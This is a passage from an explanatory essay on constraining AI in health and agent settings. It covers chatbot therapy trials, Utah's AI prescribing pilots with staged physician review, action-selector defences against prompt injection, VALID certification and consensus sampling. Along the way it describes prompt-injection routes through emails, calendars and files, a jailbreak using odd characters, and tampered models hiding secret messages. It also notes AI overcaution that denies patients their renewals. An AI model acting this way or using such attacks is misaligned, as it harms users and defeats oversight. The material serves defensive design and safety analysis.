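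For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used Meta ads to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and could keep using it for another four. The others went on a waiting list. On average, depression symptoms fell by 51% in the Therabot group, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

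These percentages include improvement that would have happened anyway. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 on the waiting list, so Therabot accounts for a little under half of the drop in its group. That is still a larger benefit than many treatments produce, and at four weeks the effect on depression was about 0.85 standard deviations.

Staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them, so a user could read a bad reply before anyone corrected it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot with human supervision, not on its own. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that generative chatbots can become dangerous in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

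This kind of supervision is hard to provide for everyone who might want a chatbot. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says there are an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. If staff have to read every message, the shortage of staff also limits how many people can use the chatbot.

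### Does the script make people less well?

Therabot's larger effect (0.85, against 0.44 for Woebot) doesn't show that generated text works about twice as well, because the two trials made different comparisons. The Woebot trial compared two weeks of the chatbot with a useful ebook, in students who volunteered because they felt low or anxious. The Therabot trial compared four weeks of the chatbot, plus staff involvement, with a waiting list that got no new treatment. People on a waiting list know that they are missing out, which can make a treatment look better than it is. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the agency's advisers thought waiting lists might not be ideal controls for such studies.

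Pooled trials provide only a little evidence about how a chatbot's method of producing replies affects its results. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025) combined 17 comparisons in adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations on average. Chatbots that retrieved existing replies had the strongest and most reliable effect, and rule-based ones had a smaller but significant effect. Generative ones may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The trials of each type also differed in their users, length and controls, which could explain the ranking.

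Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, also note that few studies compare the two types directly. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (April 2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessment alone, but their trial had no scripted group. No trial from 2026 seems to have compared a scripted chatbot with a generated one on symptoms.

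Users do describe a difference between scripted and generative chatbots. *It happened to be the perfect thing* reports interviews with 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health. Scripted chatbots already offered some of what they valued, such as a listener who is always available and doesn't judge. The sense of being deeply understood seemed newer, as did the freedom to try role-play or fiction. But all 19 had chosen to use generative AI, and the study didn't include people who had tried it and given up, who might have disagreed.

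So scripts make a chatbot worse at understanding people, and probably less pleasant for some users, but it is unknown whether they make it worse at treating depression. Any difference might not last, since *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety after three months.

### Woebot's closure and the FDA

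Woebot Health shut down its app on 30 June 2025, a date it had announced by email that spring (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Darcy, the company's founder, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. She says in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) that this was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given developers no guidance on testing products built on language models. This is Darcy's own account, and it doesn't mention any harm from the script.

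The FDA has an established route for digital treatments that don't use AI. It covers programs that support usual care, provided developers validate the software, analyse its hazards and run well-controlled trials. By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty such mental health products, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). It cleared another on 30 July 2026, for some symptoms of schizophrenia. A scripted chatbot doesn't automatically qualify for this route. Woebot's replies were fixed, but its classifiers used machine learning, so the FDA might well have treated it as an AI device.

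The FDA has not authorized any generative product for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in late September 2026 and found none of this kind. Most mental health apps avoid FDA review by being marketed as wellness products.

The FDA is still working out its position. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks how the agency should assess the risks of all kinds of medical devices that use generative AI, before and after sale. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. By early November the FDA had received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). It is also running a pilot for digital devices that includes depression and anxiety,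 but only for products used alongside clinician-supervised treatment.

UpDoc, a diabetes app cleared in December 2025, shows what the FDA has accepted so far. Patients talk to a language model about their insulin, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under their doctor's plan. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* attributes the clearance to keeping the model away from the decisions. That separation is harder in therapy, because the conversation is the treatment.

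### When the fallback does the harm

A script limits what a chatbot can say, which protects users from diet tips nobody approved, but users can still say things the writers didn't foresee. In 2018, when Woebot was still fully scripted, critics found that it had inadvertently endorsed child sexual exploitation, according to BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots*. The company fixed the problem. An encouraging line that writers approved can become an endorsement of abuse when it follows a disclosure they hadn't planned for.

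Scripted chatbots often handle the most important messages worst. Scriptwriters prepare for common problems, such as a bad day at work or trouble sleeping. Someone in danger is more likely to write something unusual, which the chatbot is more likely to misread or answer with its fallback. If the message is about an overdose, a fallback like "Sorry, let's try again" wastes time and may convince the user that nobody is listening.

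This affects how much a menu of approved answers is worth. In the earlier example, approved answers worth 0.9 covered 70% of requests and the fallback was worth 0.1, for an average of 0.66. Suppose that 2% of the messages that get the fallback come from people in crisis, and that a stock phrase harms them enough to count as −20. The fallback's average value drops from 0.1 to −0.30, and the system's average drops to 0.54, even though the approved answers are the same. A developer who tested the fallback only on ordinary messages would still value it at 0.1.

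Refusing can fail in the same way. A chatbot that stops talking when someone mentions suicide avoids saying anything wrong, but it may also end the only conversation that person has about it. Giving helpline numbers is better, though a frightened person still has to make the call. The 2017 version of Woebot sent these numbers automatically to students who reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The FDA's advisers suggested a button that would reach further help, including emergency services, with a single tap. They also wanted patients to agree on an emergency plan with their clinician before using the device.

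All of these depend on detecting the crisis. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages come from people in danger, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Ten messages from people in danger get an ordinary reply, and 495 others get helpline numbers unnecessarily. A more sensitive setting might miss only two but wrongly flag 20% of the rest, or 1,980 messages. That might be worthwhile if a false alarm only adds unneeded helpline numbers, but it would be a bad choice if every alarm ended the conversation, because many people would learn not to mention how they felt.

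A refusal that harms people in a crisis also can't serve as the safe starting action that SafeOpt and similar methods need. If the limit is harm to 1% of people in each kind of situation, and refusing harms 2% of those in crisis, the algorithm has no safe starting action for them. It would first need a better fallback, such as a trained person who can answer immediately.

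## Fixed lists of actions: software agents and Utah's prescribing pilots

A therapy chatbot treats people through what it says, so a developer who wants to control the treatment has to approve the wording. Many other assistants mainly carry out tasks, such as cancelling an order or renewing a prescription. Their developers can approve a list of actions instead, and the exact wording of the replies matters less.

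This approach is useful for software agents, which are language models that can operate other programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a particularly strict version called the action-selector. The model reads a user's request and picks one or more actions that developers wrote in advance. Ordinary software then carries them out, and the model never reads the results.

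One example is a customer service chatbot with three actions. It can fetch a link to the customer's last order, point to the settings page for passwords, or point to the settings page for payment details. Customers can phrase their requests in countless ways, but the chatbot can take only these three actions.

### Outcomes that can't happen

The design protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against this. They therefore want the surrounding software to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action, even if the model follows instructions in that text.

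An action-selector achieves this for text that arrives from outside the conversation, because the model chooses an action before an email or a file comes back and never sees the contents. The software also gives the model no way to take an action that isn't on the list, so the chatbot with three actions can't issue a refund, whatever anyone writes to it. Like Smart Reply's tree of permitted sentences, the list works however bad the model's judgement is.

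The model must read the user's request, so a malicious or badly phrased request can still make it choose the wrong item on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the request before the system writes its reply, so that the request can't influence the wording.

### Filling in the blanks

Few useful actions can be fully specified in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in. Reserving a repeat prescription is a single approved action for the pharmacy assistant, but with 5,000 patients, 300 drugs and any quantity from 1 to 90 tablets, it has 135 million versions, nearly all of them wrong.

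Ordinary code can remove most of these. It can take the patient's identity from the login instead of the conversation, accept only drugs on that patient's current record, and offer only 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. That leaves twelve possible versions for a patient with four repeat medicines, few enough for a pharmacist to consider each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a similar identity check for a furniture retailer's chatbot, which might otherwise return another customer's order.

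The source of an action's details also matters. An action-selector takes them from the user's request. In a looser design called plan-then-execute, the model first commits to a sequence of actions, but data it reads later can supply some of the details. Suppose a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Nothing in the calendar can add another action or change the recipient. But anyone who can write to the calendar can influence what the email says, so the boss may get a misleading message even though both actions were approved.

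### What the agent can no longer do

The paper's ten case studies are design exercises without measurements, but they show where an action-selector loses usefulness. In one, a user might ask an assistant that manages computer files to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into one folder. An action-selector can't open the files to see which ones are about tax. Its developers could write a command that moves every PDF with "tax" in its name, but this would miss a scanned receipt called "IMG_2041". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the design mostly loses the benefit of using a language model for the search. They apply the action-selector to only two of the ten applications, the file assistant and the furniture retailer's chatbot.

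The paper's preferred design for the file assistant has a separate copy of the model read each file and return only a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no. A malicious file may still end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect what happens to other files.

For the furniture retailer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the software compare each message with a list of requests the developers foresaw and carry out a listed request if the message is similar enough. The software then blocks reasonable requests that nobody foresaw, which is the same coverage problem that any menu has. Someone could also manipulate the similarity measure, but this worries them less because everything on the list is "presumably" safe to execute. Looking up opening hours is safe, but cancelling an order is safe only if it is the right order and the customer wants to cancel it.

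The chatbot could ask the customer to confirm, which would catch some errors, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Utah's prescribing pilots also rely on human checks, but physicians do the checking, and they know more than the patient about which prescriptions are dangerous.

### Renewing a doctor's prescription

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these pilots are possible because the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. It can do this only together with the agency that regulates the industry. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot in which its AI handles prescription renewals for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

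The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets the AI renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it and it is on an attached list. The AI may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by JAMA Health Forum, gives the number of medicines as 192. The pilot excludes controlled and addictive substances, according to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A provider has therefore made most of the decisions before the AI sees the request, and the AI decides only whether the patient should continue the medicine and for how long.

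In return, the state's licensing division doesn't enforce certain rules, including those against unlicensed practice, for these renewals. Patients who are harmed can still sue. Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

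Doctronic may not learn of many bad reactions, because patients may go to an emergency room or their usual doctor without telling the company. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but physicians were still authorising every renewal. The lack of reports is therefore evidence that the AI was safe with physician review, but it doesn't show that the AI would have been safe alone.

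The office also mentions that an outside team tested the system and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops would prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. A hard stop is valuable here because it doesn't depend on the AI recognising a lie.

The first five months produced more informative results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommendation to renew in six or seven of every 100 requests. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

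Doctronic's application had cited a much higher figure from a study co-written by the company's chief executive. Across 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Renewals are a different task, and the study may have used a looser definition of agreement, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on a company's earlier tests when its AI is used for a new task.

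The 9% of recommendations that physicians disagreed with weren't necessarily dangerous. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The disagreements generally involved mild risks, and the AI tended to be too cautious.

The slides present this overcaution as good, but a patient whose request fails may run out of blood pressure tablets. Doctronic offers video visits with a physician for $39, while an AI renewal costs $4 according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A video visit is a far better fallback than a bare refusal, as long as the patient can afford it and books it in time.

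In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend the pilot, noting in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every decision. The state's slides list changes that include outside validation of Doctronic's data and the removal of one drug from the list. An advantage of a fixed list is that the state can remove a drug without relying on retraining to change the model's behavior.

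### Starting a new treatment

The AI in Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, makes a harder decision because it chooses a patient's first treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. To make up for this, Nolla picked a milder condition and a short list of medicines. The pilot covers adults whose acne isn't severe and offers only topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can select only from treatment pathways approved in advance.

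Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that they also check in every week, and that a clinician takes over if they don't get the results they want or if they need a medicine that isn't topical. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what outcomes it has observed. The company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and it says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Neither Nolla nor the state seems to have published results from the pilot yet.

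Utah's prescribing pilots all reduce physician review in stages, including one by Legion Health for some psychiatric medicines:

| Pilot | Physicians or other clinicians approve before use | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 renewals in each drug class | Random sample of about 10% |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then continuing samples |
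| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | Prescriptions for the first 100 patients | Every case up to 500 patients, then a sample |

Accounts of Nolla's plan differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample in the last stage, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives 10% of each month's prescriptions. ABC News also reports that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

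To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

Nolla's 95% requirement is not very demanding if it applies to only 100 decisions. An AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of passing. The requirement also treats all disagreements alike, so a disagreement over two similar creams lowers the score as much as a missed allergy.

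The ban on serious adverse events fills part of this gap, but it hardly tests the AI in the first stage. If the AI proposes something dangerous and a physician stops it, no adverse event occurs and the case counts as an ordinary disagreement. Outcomes reflect the AI's decisions alone only in the second stage, when patients receive prescriptions nobody has checked.

### What 500 clean cases show

Suppose physicians review 500 patients' prescriptions and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^500. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

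p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

So the AI could be making a serious error for about one patient in 167. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives an approximation of this rate.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate at 95% confidence | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

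The true rate may be much lower than these limits. But even a fairly bad system, one that makes a serious error for one patient in 500, has a 37% chance of making none in 500 cases.

Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors cause. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes irritation that stops when the patient stops using it. For a blood thinner, 500 clean cases would be far too few. Nolla's choice of condition probably does more for safety than its review schedule, and the argument would be much weaker if it used the same schedule for riskier medicines. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company is exploring birth control.

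The calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble the ones already reviewed, and that the physicians notice every error. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition that makes one of the treatments dangerous. Only about 25 of the 500 will have it, and even if the physicians find no errors in those 25 cases, the error rate in that group could still be 11%. If the physicians catch only 80% of errors, the limit for all patients rises from 0.6% to 0.75%.

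After the second stage, the evidence accumulates more slowly. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them contain a serious error. With a 10% sample, a physician sees the first error after five months on average, when ten patients have received a bad prescription. Nolla also has a physician review every case with a side effect or an escalation. That should catch harm much sooner when patients notice it, but not a treatment that fails unnoticed because the patient doesn't have acne.

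### How close is this to cautious exploration?

Like a safe bandit algorithm, staged review starts from decisions people already trust, in this case physicians' decisions, and gives an untested system more freedom as the evidence grows.

The first stage even has an advantage over bandit algorithms, which have to try an option on someone to learn about it. A physician can judge a prescription before the patient gets it, so the AI's mistakes provide information without hurting anyone. But that information is an opinion, and physicians can overlook the same problems as the AI.

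But nobody designed Nolla's pilot as a bandit algorithm, and none of the theorems apply to it. Conservative UCB checks before every trial whether its budget could cover a bad result, while Nolla's formal checks for more autonomy come only between stages. Nolla's AI also doesn't choose cases for how informative they would be, because it treats whoever downloads the app and qualifies.

The sizes of the stages don't follow from a safety threshold, either. If Utah wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one prescription in 1,000 contained a serious error, it would need to see about 3,000 prescriptions without one before letting the AI prescribe alone. Nolla's AI starts prescribing alone after 100 patients. That may be a sensible judgement about acceptable risk for acne, but it doesn't guarantee a particular error rate.

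SafeOpt and Nolla's pilot differ most in how they treat unfamiliar cases. SafeOpt tries only settings that its evidence covers, no matter how many other settings have gone well. Once the pilot reaches its last stage, a patient with an unusual medical history gets the same light review as everyone else, even if no earlier patient was similar.

Doctronic's rule of 250 reviewed renewals per drug class is closer to SafeOpt, because good results with blood pressure tablets don't give the AI more freedom with antidepressants. Nolla could apply the same idea to patients by continuing to ask physicians for approval in advance whenever a patient belongs to a group they have rarely reviewed, such as people who take a particular medicine. This would take more of the physicians' time, but mainly on the cases where they are most likely to find a problem.

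If Nolla replaced the underlying model halfway through the pilot, a clean record from the earlier cases would be much weaker evidence about the new model than about the old one. A cautious rule would send the new model back to the first stage.

### The right medicine for the wrong patient

A fixed list limits which actions an AI can take, but an approved action can still cause harm if its details are wrong or it is used for the wrong patient. Suppose a doctor prescribes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug that can injure a fetus, and the patient later becomes pregnant. An AI limited to renewals can't change her drug or increase her dose, but it might renew the prescription for another 90 days when the doctor who approved it no longer would.

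Something similar can happen in the acne pilot. Rosacea can look like acne, and some acne creams make rosacea worse. If the AI mistakes rosacea for acne, the patient gets an approved treatment for a condition they don't have. A shorter list reduces the damage such a mistake can do, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

Software can check a quantity or confirm that a drug is on the list, but it needs current information about the patient to check that their situation hasn't changed. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. It compared the benefits of access with the information that doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair because doctors often renew without seeing the patient. The state's slides list stricter requirements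 for health records among the improvements to the pilot. Even a complete record wouldn't show a pregnancy that the patient hadn't told anyone about, so the AI would also have to ask.

A chatbot that only provides information can make the same kind of mistake. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one that answers questions about a medicine by displaying passages from its official leaflet. Every word comes from an approved text, but the chatbot may omit the passage about who shouldn't take the medicine. The pharmacy could require that passage in every answer about the drug, just as it could require a question about pregnancy before every renewal of an ACE inhibitor. Such rules cover only dangers that someone anticipated, and they apply to one action at a time, so they can miss harm from a combination of permitted actions.

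## VALID and consensus sampling: limiting free text by what reference models would say

A list of three actions is enough for a furniture retailer's chatbot, but a health assistant has to answer unforeseen questions in text that nobody has approved in advance. Its developer can still limit that text by using probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so software can compare a reply's probability under the model that wrote it with its probability under a reference model, and block the reply if the two differ too much.

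*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) used this comparison to stop models from copying protected works. The reference was a model trained without the protected work. VALID later adapted the idea to keep a chatbot on its subject, and consensus sampling adapted it to protect users when one of several models is faulty or has been tampered with.

### A guide that never sees the prompt

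*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. VALID is meant to limit such failures, even for tricks nobody has invented yet.

It uses two models. The large one, L, is a general-purpose model that writes the replies. The small one, G, is a guide trained only on text about the permitted subject. For each request x, the system goes through these steps:

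1. L proposes a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives this reply to this request, and G(y), the probability that G produces the same text without seeing the request.
3. If log₂[L(y|x)/G(y)] is at most k × N, the system sends the reply.
4. Otherwise L proposes another. After T failed proposals the system abstains, which means that it returns no substantive answer.

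The developer sets k, and a lower k is stricter. With k = 2, L's probability can be at most 4 times G's per token. Suppose L gives each token of a reply a probability of 0.1. If the reply is about health, G might give each token 0.05, so the ratio is 2 and the reply passes. If it is about tax fraud, G might give each token only 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and the system blocks the reply.

The limit has to grow with the reply's length because the ratio does. If the system allowed a total ratio of one million regardless of length, the tax reply would pass at five tokens, with a ratio of 100,000 (10⁵), and the health reply would fail at 25 tokens, with a ratio of about 34 million (2²⁵).

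Emde and colleagues prove that, for every request x, the probability that the system returns y is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

In any one attempt, the system returns y only if L proposes it and the test accepts it. L proposes y with probability L(y|x), and the test accepts y only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). So each attempt returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and T attempts return it with probability at most T times that. The bound doesn't depend on the request, so no wording of the request can break it. For a ten-token version of the tax reply, with k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴.

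An attacker can get a forbidden sentence through only with prompts that rarely produce it. If a user tells the chatbot to repeat "The cow drinks milk", that sentence becomes very likely under L, which raises the ratio and gets the sentence blocked. The sentence is less likely if the user asks "Which animal drinks milk?", so it may pass.

The test is also stricter than a limit on KL divergence, because it applies to each reply instead of to an average over replies. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that a KL limit stops being reliable for an advanced agent if the reference is a model that has learned to predict a trusted policy. VALID's guide is a learned predictor too, but L isn't trained to get past it. A developer who trained L on which replies passed might run into a similar problem.

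VALID generates responses with the general model and uses the guide only to check them, so the guide doesn't have to generate good text itself. On a toy task of sorting characters, a small guide trained only on the permitted task was right about 60% of the time, while the general model was right over 90% of the time.

### What the certificate cost on medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID with Llama-3-8B, an older model from 2024, as L. They trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, on about 200,000 question-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions, and on some of L's replies. For off-topic text, they used SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset, without its medical categories.

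They then certified the model by choosing k so that the bound was at most a target, ε, for every off-topic text in the sample. Without this certificate, the model answered 73.4% of the PubMedQA test questions correctly. It answered 66.7% correctly with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

A question counts toward the score only if L correctly chooses "yes", "no" or "maybe" and VALID would accept the benchmark's own long answer. With the stricter certificate, VALID rejected that long answer for about 35% of the questions that L got right, compared with 9% for the looser one. The benchmark doesn't measure the quality of L's own long answers, but in a separate test on text that L had written, VALID also distinguished well between medical and off-topic replies.

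A guide can also be trained on too narrow a range of text. One that had learned from research questions gave a low probability to many correct answers to medical questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The score on these was 14.1% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% with ε = 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on exam-style answers would help.

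Letting L try again reduces false rejections while loosening the bound relatively little. In the PubMedQA setup, allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejection rate over much of the tested range and made the bound only five times looser.

The certificate covers the sampled texts. The researchers had removed replies that weren't clearly off-topic, such as "10 million people every year", which could also describe a disease. They also concentrated on replies of at least ten tokens. A developer can compute the bound for any other text, such as a particular guide to tax fraud, only once they have that text.

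### Each string has its own limit

A harmful reply can harm a user in any of its wordings. If it has twelve places where any of ten wordings would do, there are 10¹² versions of it. Limiting the probability of each version to 10⁻¹⁰ only limits their total probability to 100, which doesn't constrain the chance that a user gets one of them because a probability can't exceed 1.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits over all forbidden strings, because there are far too many and nobody can list them precisely, so they use the limit for the worst single string. But their example of how to choose ε treats that limit as if it covered the whole set. For a system that handles ten requests per second and whose operator can tolerate one off-topic reply from the test set per year, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, that keeps any single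 string below one expected reply a year. If the set contains 10,000 strings and each is at its limit, the certificate allows about 3,150 such replies a year.

A developer could try to use the guide to limit the total probability of all harmful replies. For harmful replies of the same length N, the individual bounds add up to 2^(kN) × T × (the guide's total probability of producing any of them). This bound is correct but rarely useful, because 2^(kN) is enormous. With k = 5.35, the value that best separated medical from off-topic text in the experiment, it is about 10³² for a 20-token reply. Getting the bound below 10⁻⁵ for replies of that length would require the guide's total probability of producing them to be below 10⁻³⁷.

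The copyright method avoids this factor by limiting the total ratio regardless of length. If no text can be more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model, then no class of texts can be either, however many paraphrases it contains. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) gives this bound for the class of all texts substantially similar to a given work. It also proves that a model can meet the standard and still enable word-for-word copying, because the protection covers only a single prompt that doesn't depend on the training data. With a fixed ratio, a chatbot's long, harmless answers also fail the test again.

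Software can directly limit a class of responses if someone can define that class exactly. *BEAVER* (2025) verifies, among other things, whether a model will reveal an address from a leaked Enron dataset, which a program can detect by checking the text against a list. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in that test gave a probability above 10% of revealing an address. Software can't limit "dangerous advice about stroke medication" in the same way because that class has no exact definition.

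### "Once a year"

The guide's probability for a reply, G(y), doesn't depend on the request, so it can't be used to check whether the reply fits the request. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer to "How often is a tax report due?" and terrible advice in reply to "How often should I shower?", but G(y) is the same for both. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. "You should shower once a year" would be very unlikely under a guide trained only on tax text.

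VALID works when the wrong answer is off-topic, but a pharmacy assistant's most dangerous answers are about medicines, so they are on-topic. Emde and colleagues note that a guide model like theirs usually can't distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they think VALID can probably silence a model but not align it. It could stop customers from using the assistant to plan tax fraud, but it would do little to stop the assistant from recommending a dose of 100 mg instead of 10 mg.

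The choice of k has the same weakness. It depends on how many good replies the test blocks and how unlikely off-topic text becomes, and neither number measures harm. Conformal policy control instead sets a likelihood limit from data on harmful outcomes.

### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) aims to protect against harm that nobody can detect by inspecting a model's output. For example, code can contain a hidden security hole, and an ordinary-looking picture can carry a secret message. Consensus sampling compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same reply. All the models receive the request, so the method takes context into account, unlike VALID.

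The operator chooses s, the number of models they believe to be safe, without having to know which ones these are, and R, the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the software picks a model at random, has it write a reply, and looks up the probability of that reply under every model. It then accepts the reply with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

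If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose the pharmacy has three models and sets s = 2, and someone has tampered with model C. A customer asks about drinking wine with stroke medication:

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please check with your pharmacist first" | 4% | 2% | 3% | 2.5/3, or 83% |
| "Yes, as much as you like" | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 90% | about 1 in 300,000 |

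The software proposes the second reply in 30% of rounds, because it picks C a third of the time and C nearly always writes that reply. It then accepts the reply with a probability of only 1/300,000, so the chance of both happening in a given round is one in a million. That is the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give the reply. The same holds for every reply, because the average of all the models' probabilities is both the chance of proposing the reply and the divisor in the chance of accepting it, so it cancels.

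The bound on a whole class of harmful replies follows from this. For each reply, the s lowest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities under any particular s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over the class shows that the risk per round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, and over R rounds

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

Paraphrases don't weaken this bound, because "risk" already means the total probability of every harmful reply. The bound holds without a definition of harm, since it applies to every possible set of replies at once. It also limits secret messages from a tampered model to log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 4.4 bits for R = 20, though the total can grow over repeated answers.

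### The price of more rounds

The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the probability that the software accepts a reply in a single round. Z depends on how much the models' probabilities overlap. It is 1 when each reply has the same probability under all the models, and close to 0 when the models would almost never write the same reply.

If the s safest models have an average risk of one in a million, the trade looks like this:

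| Rounds, R | Bound on risk | Abstention if Z = 0.1 | Abstention if Z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 500 | 1 in 2,000 | almost 0% | 0.7% |

With R = 20, the risk is therefore at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, but whether the assistant is usable depends on Z.

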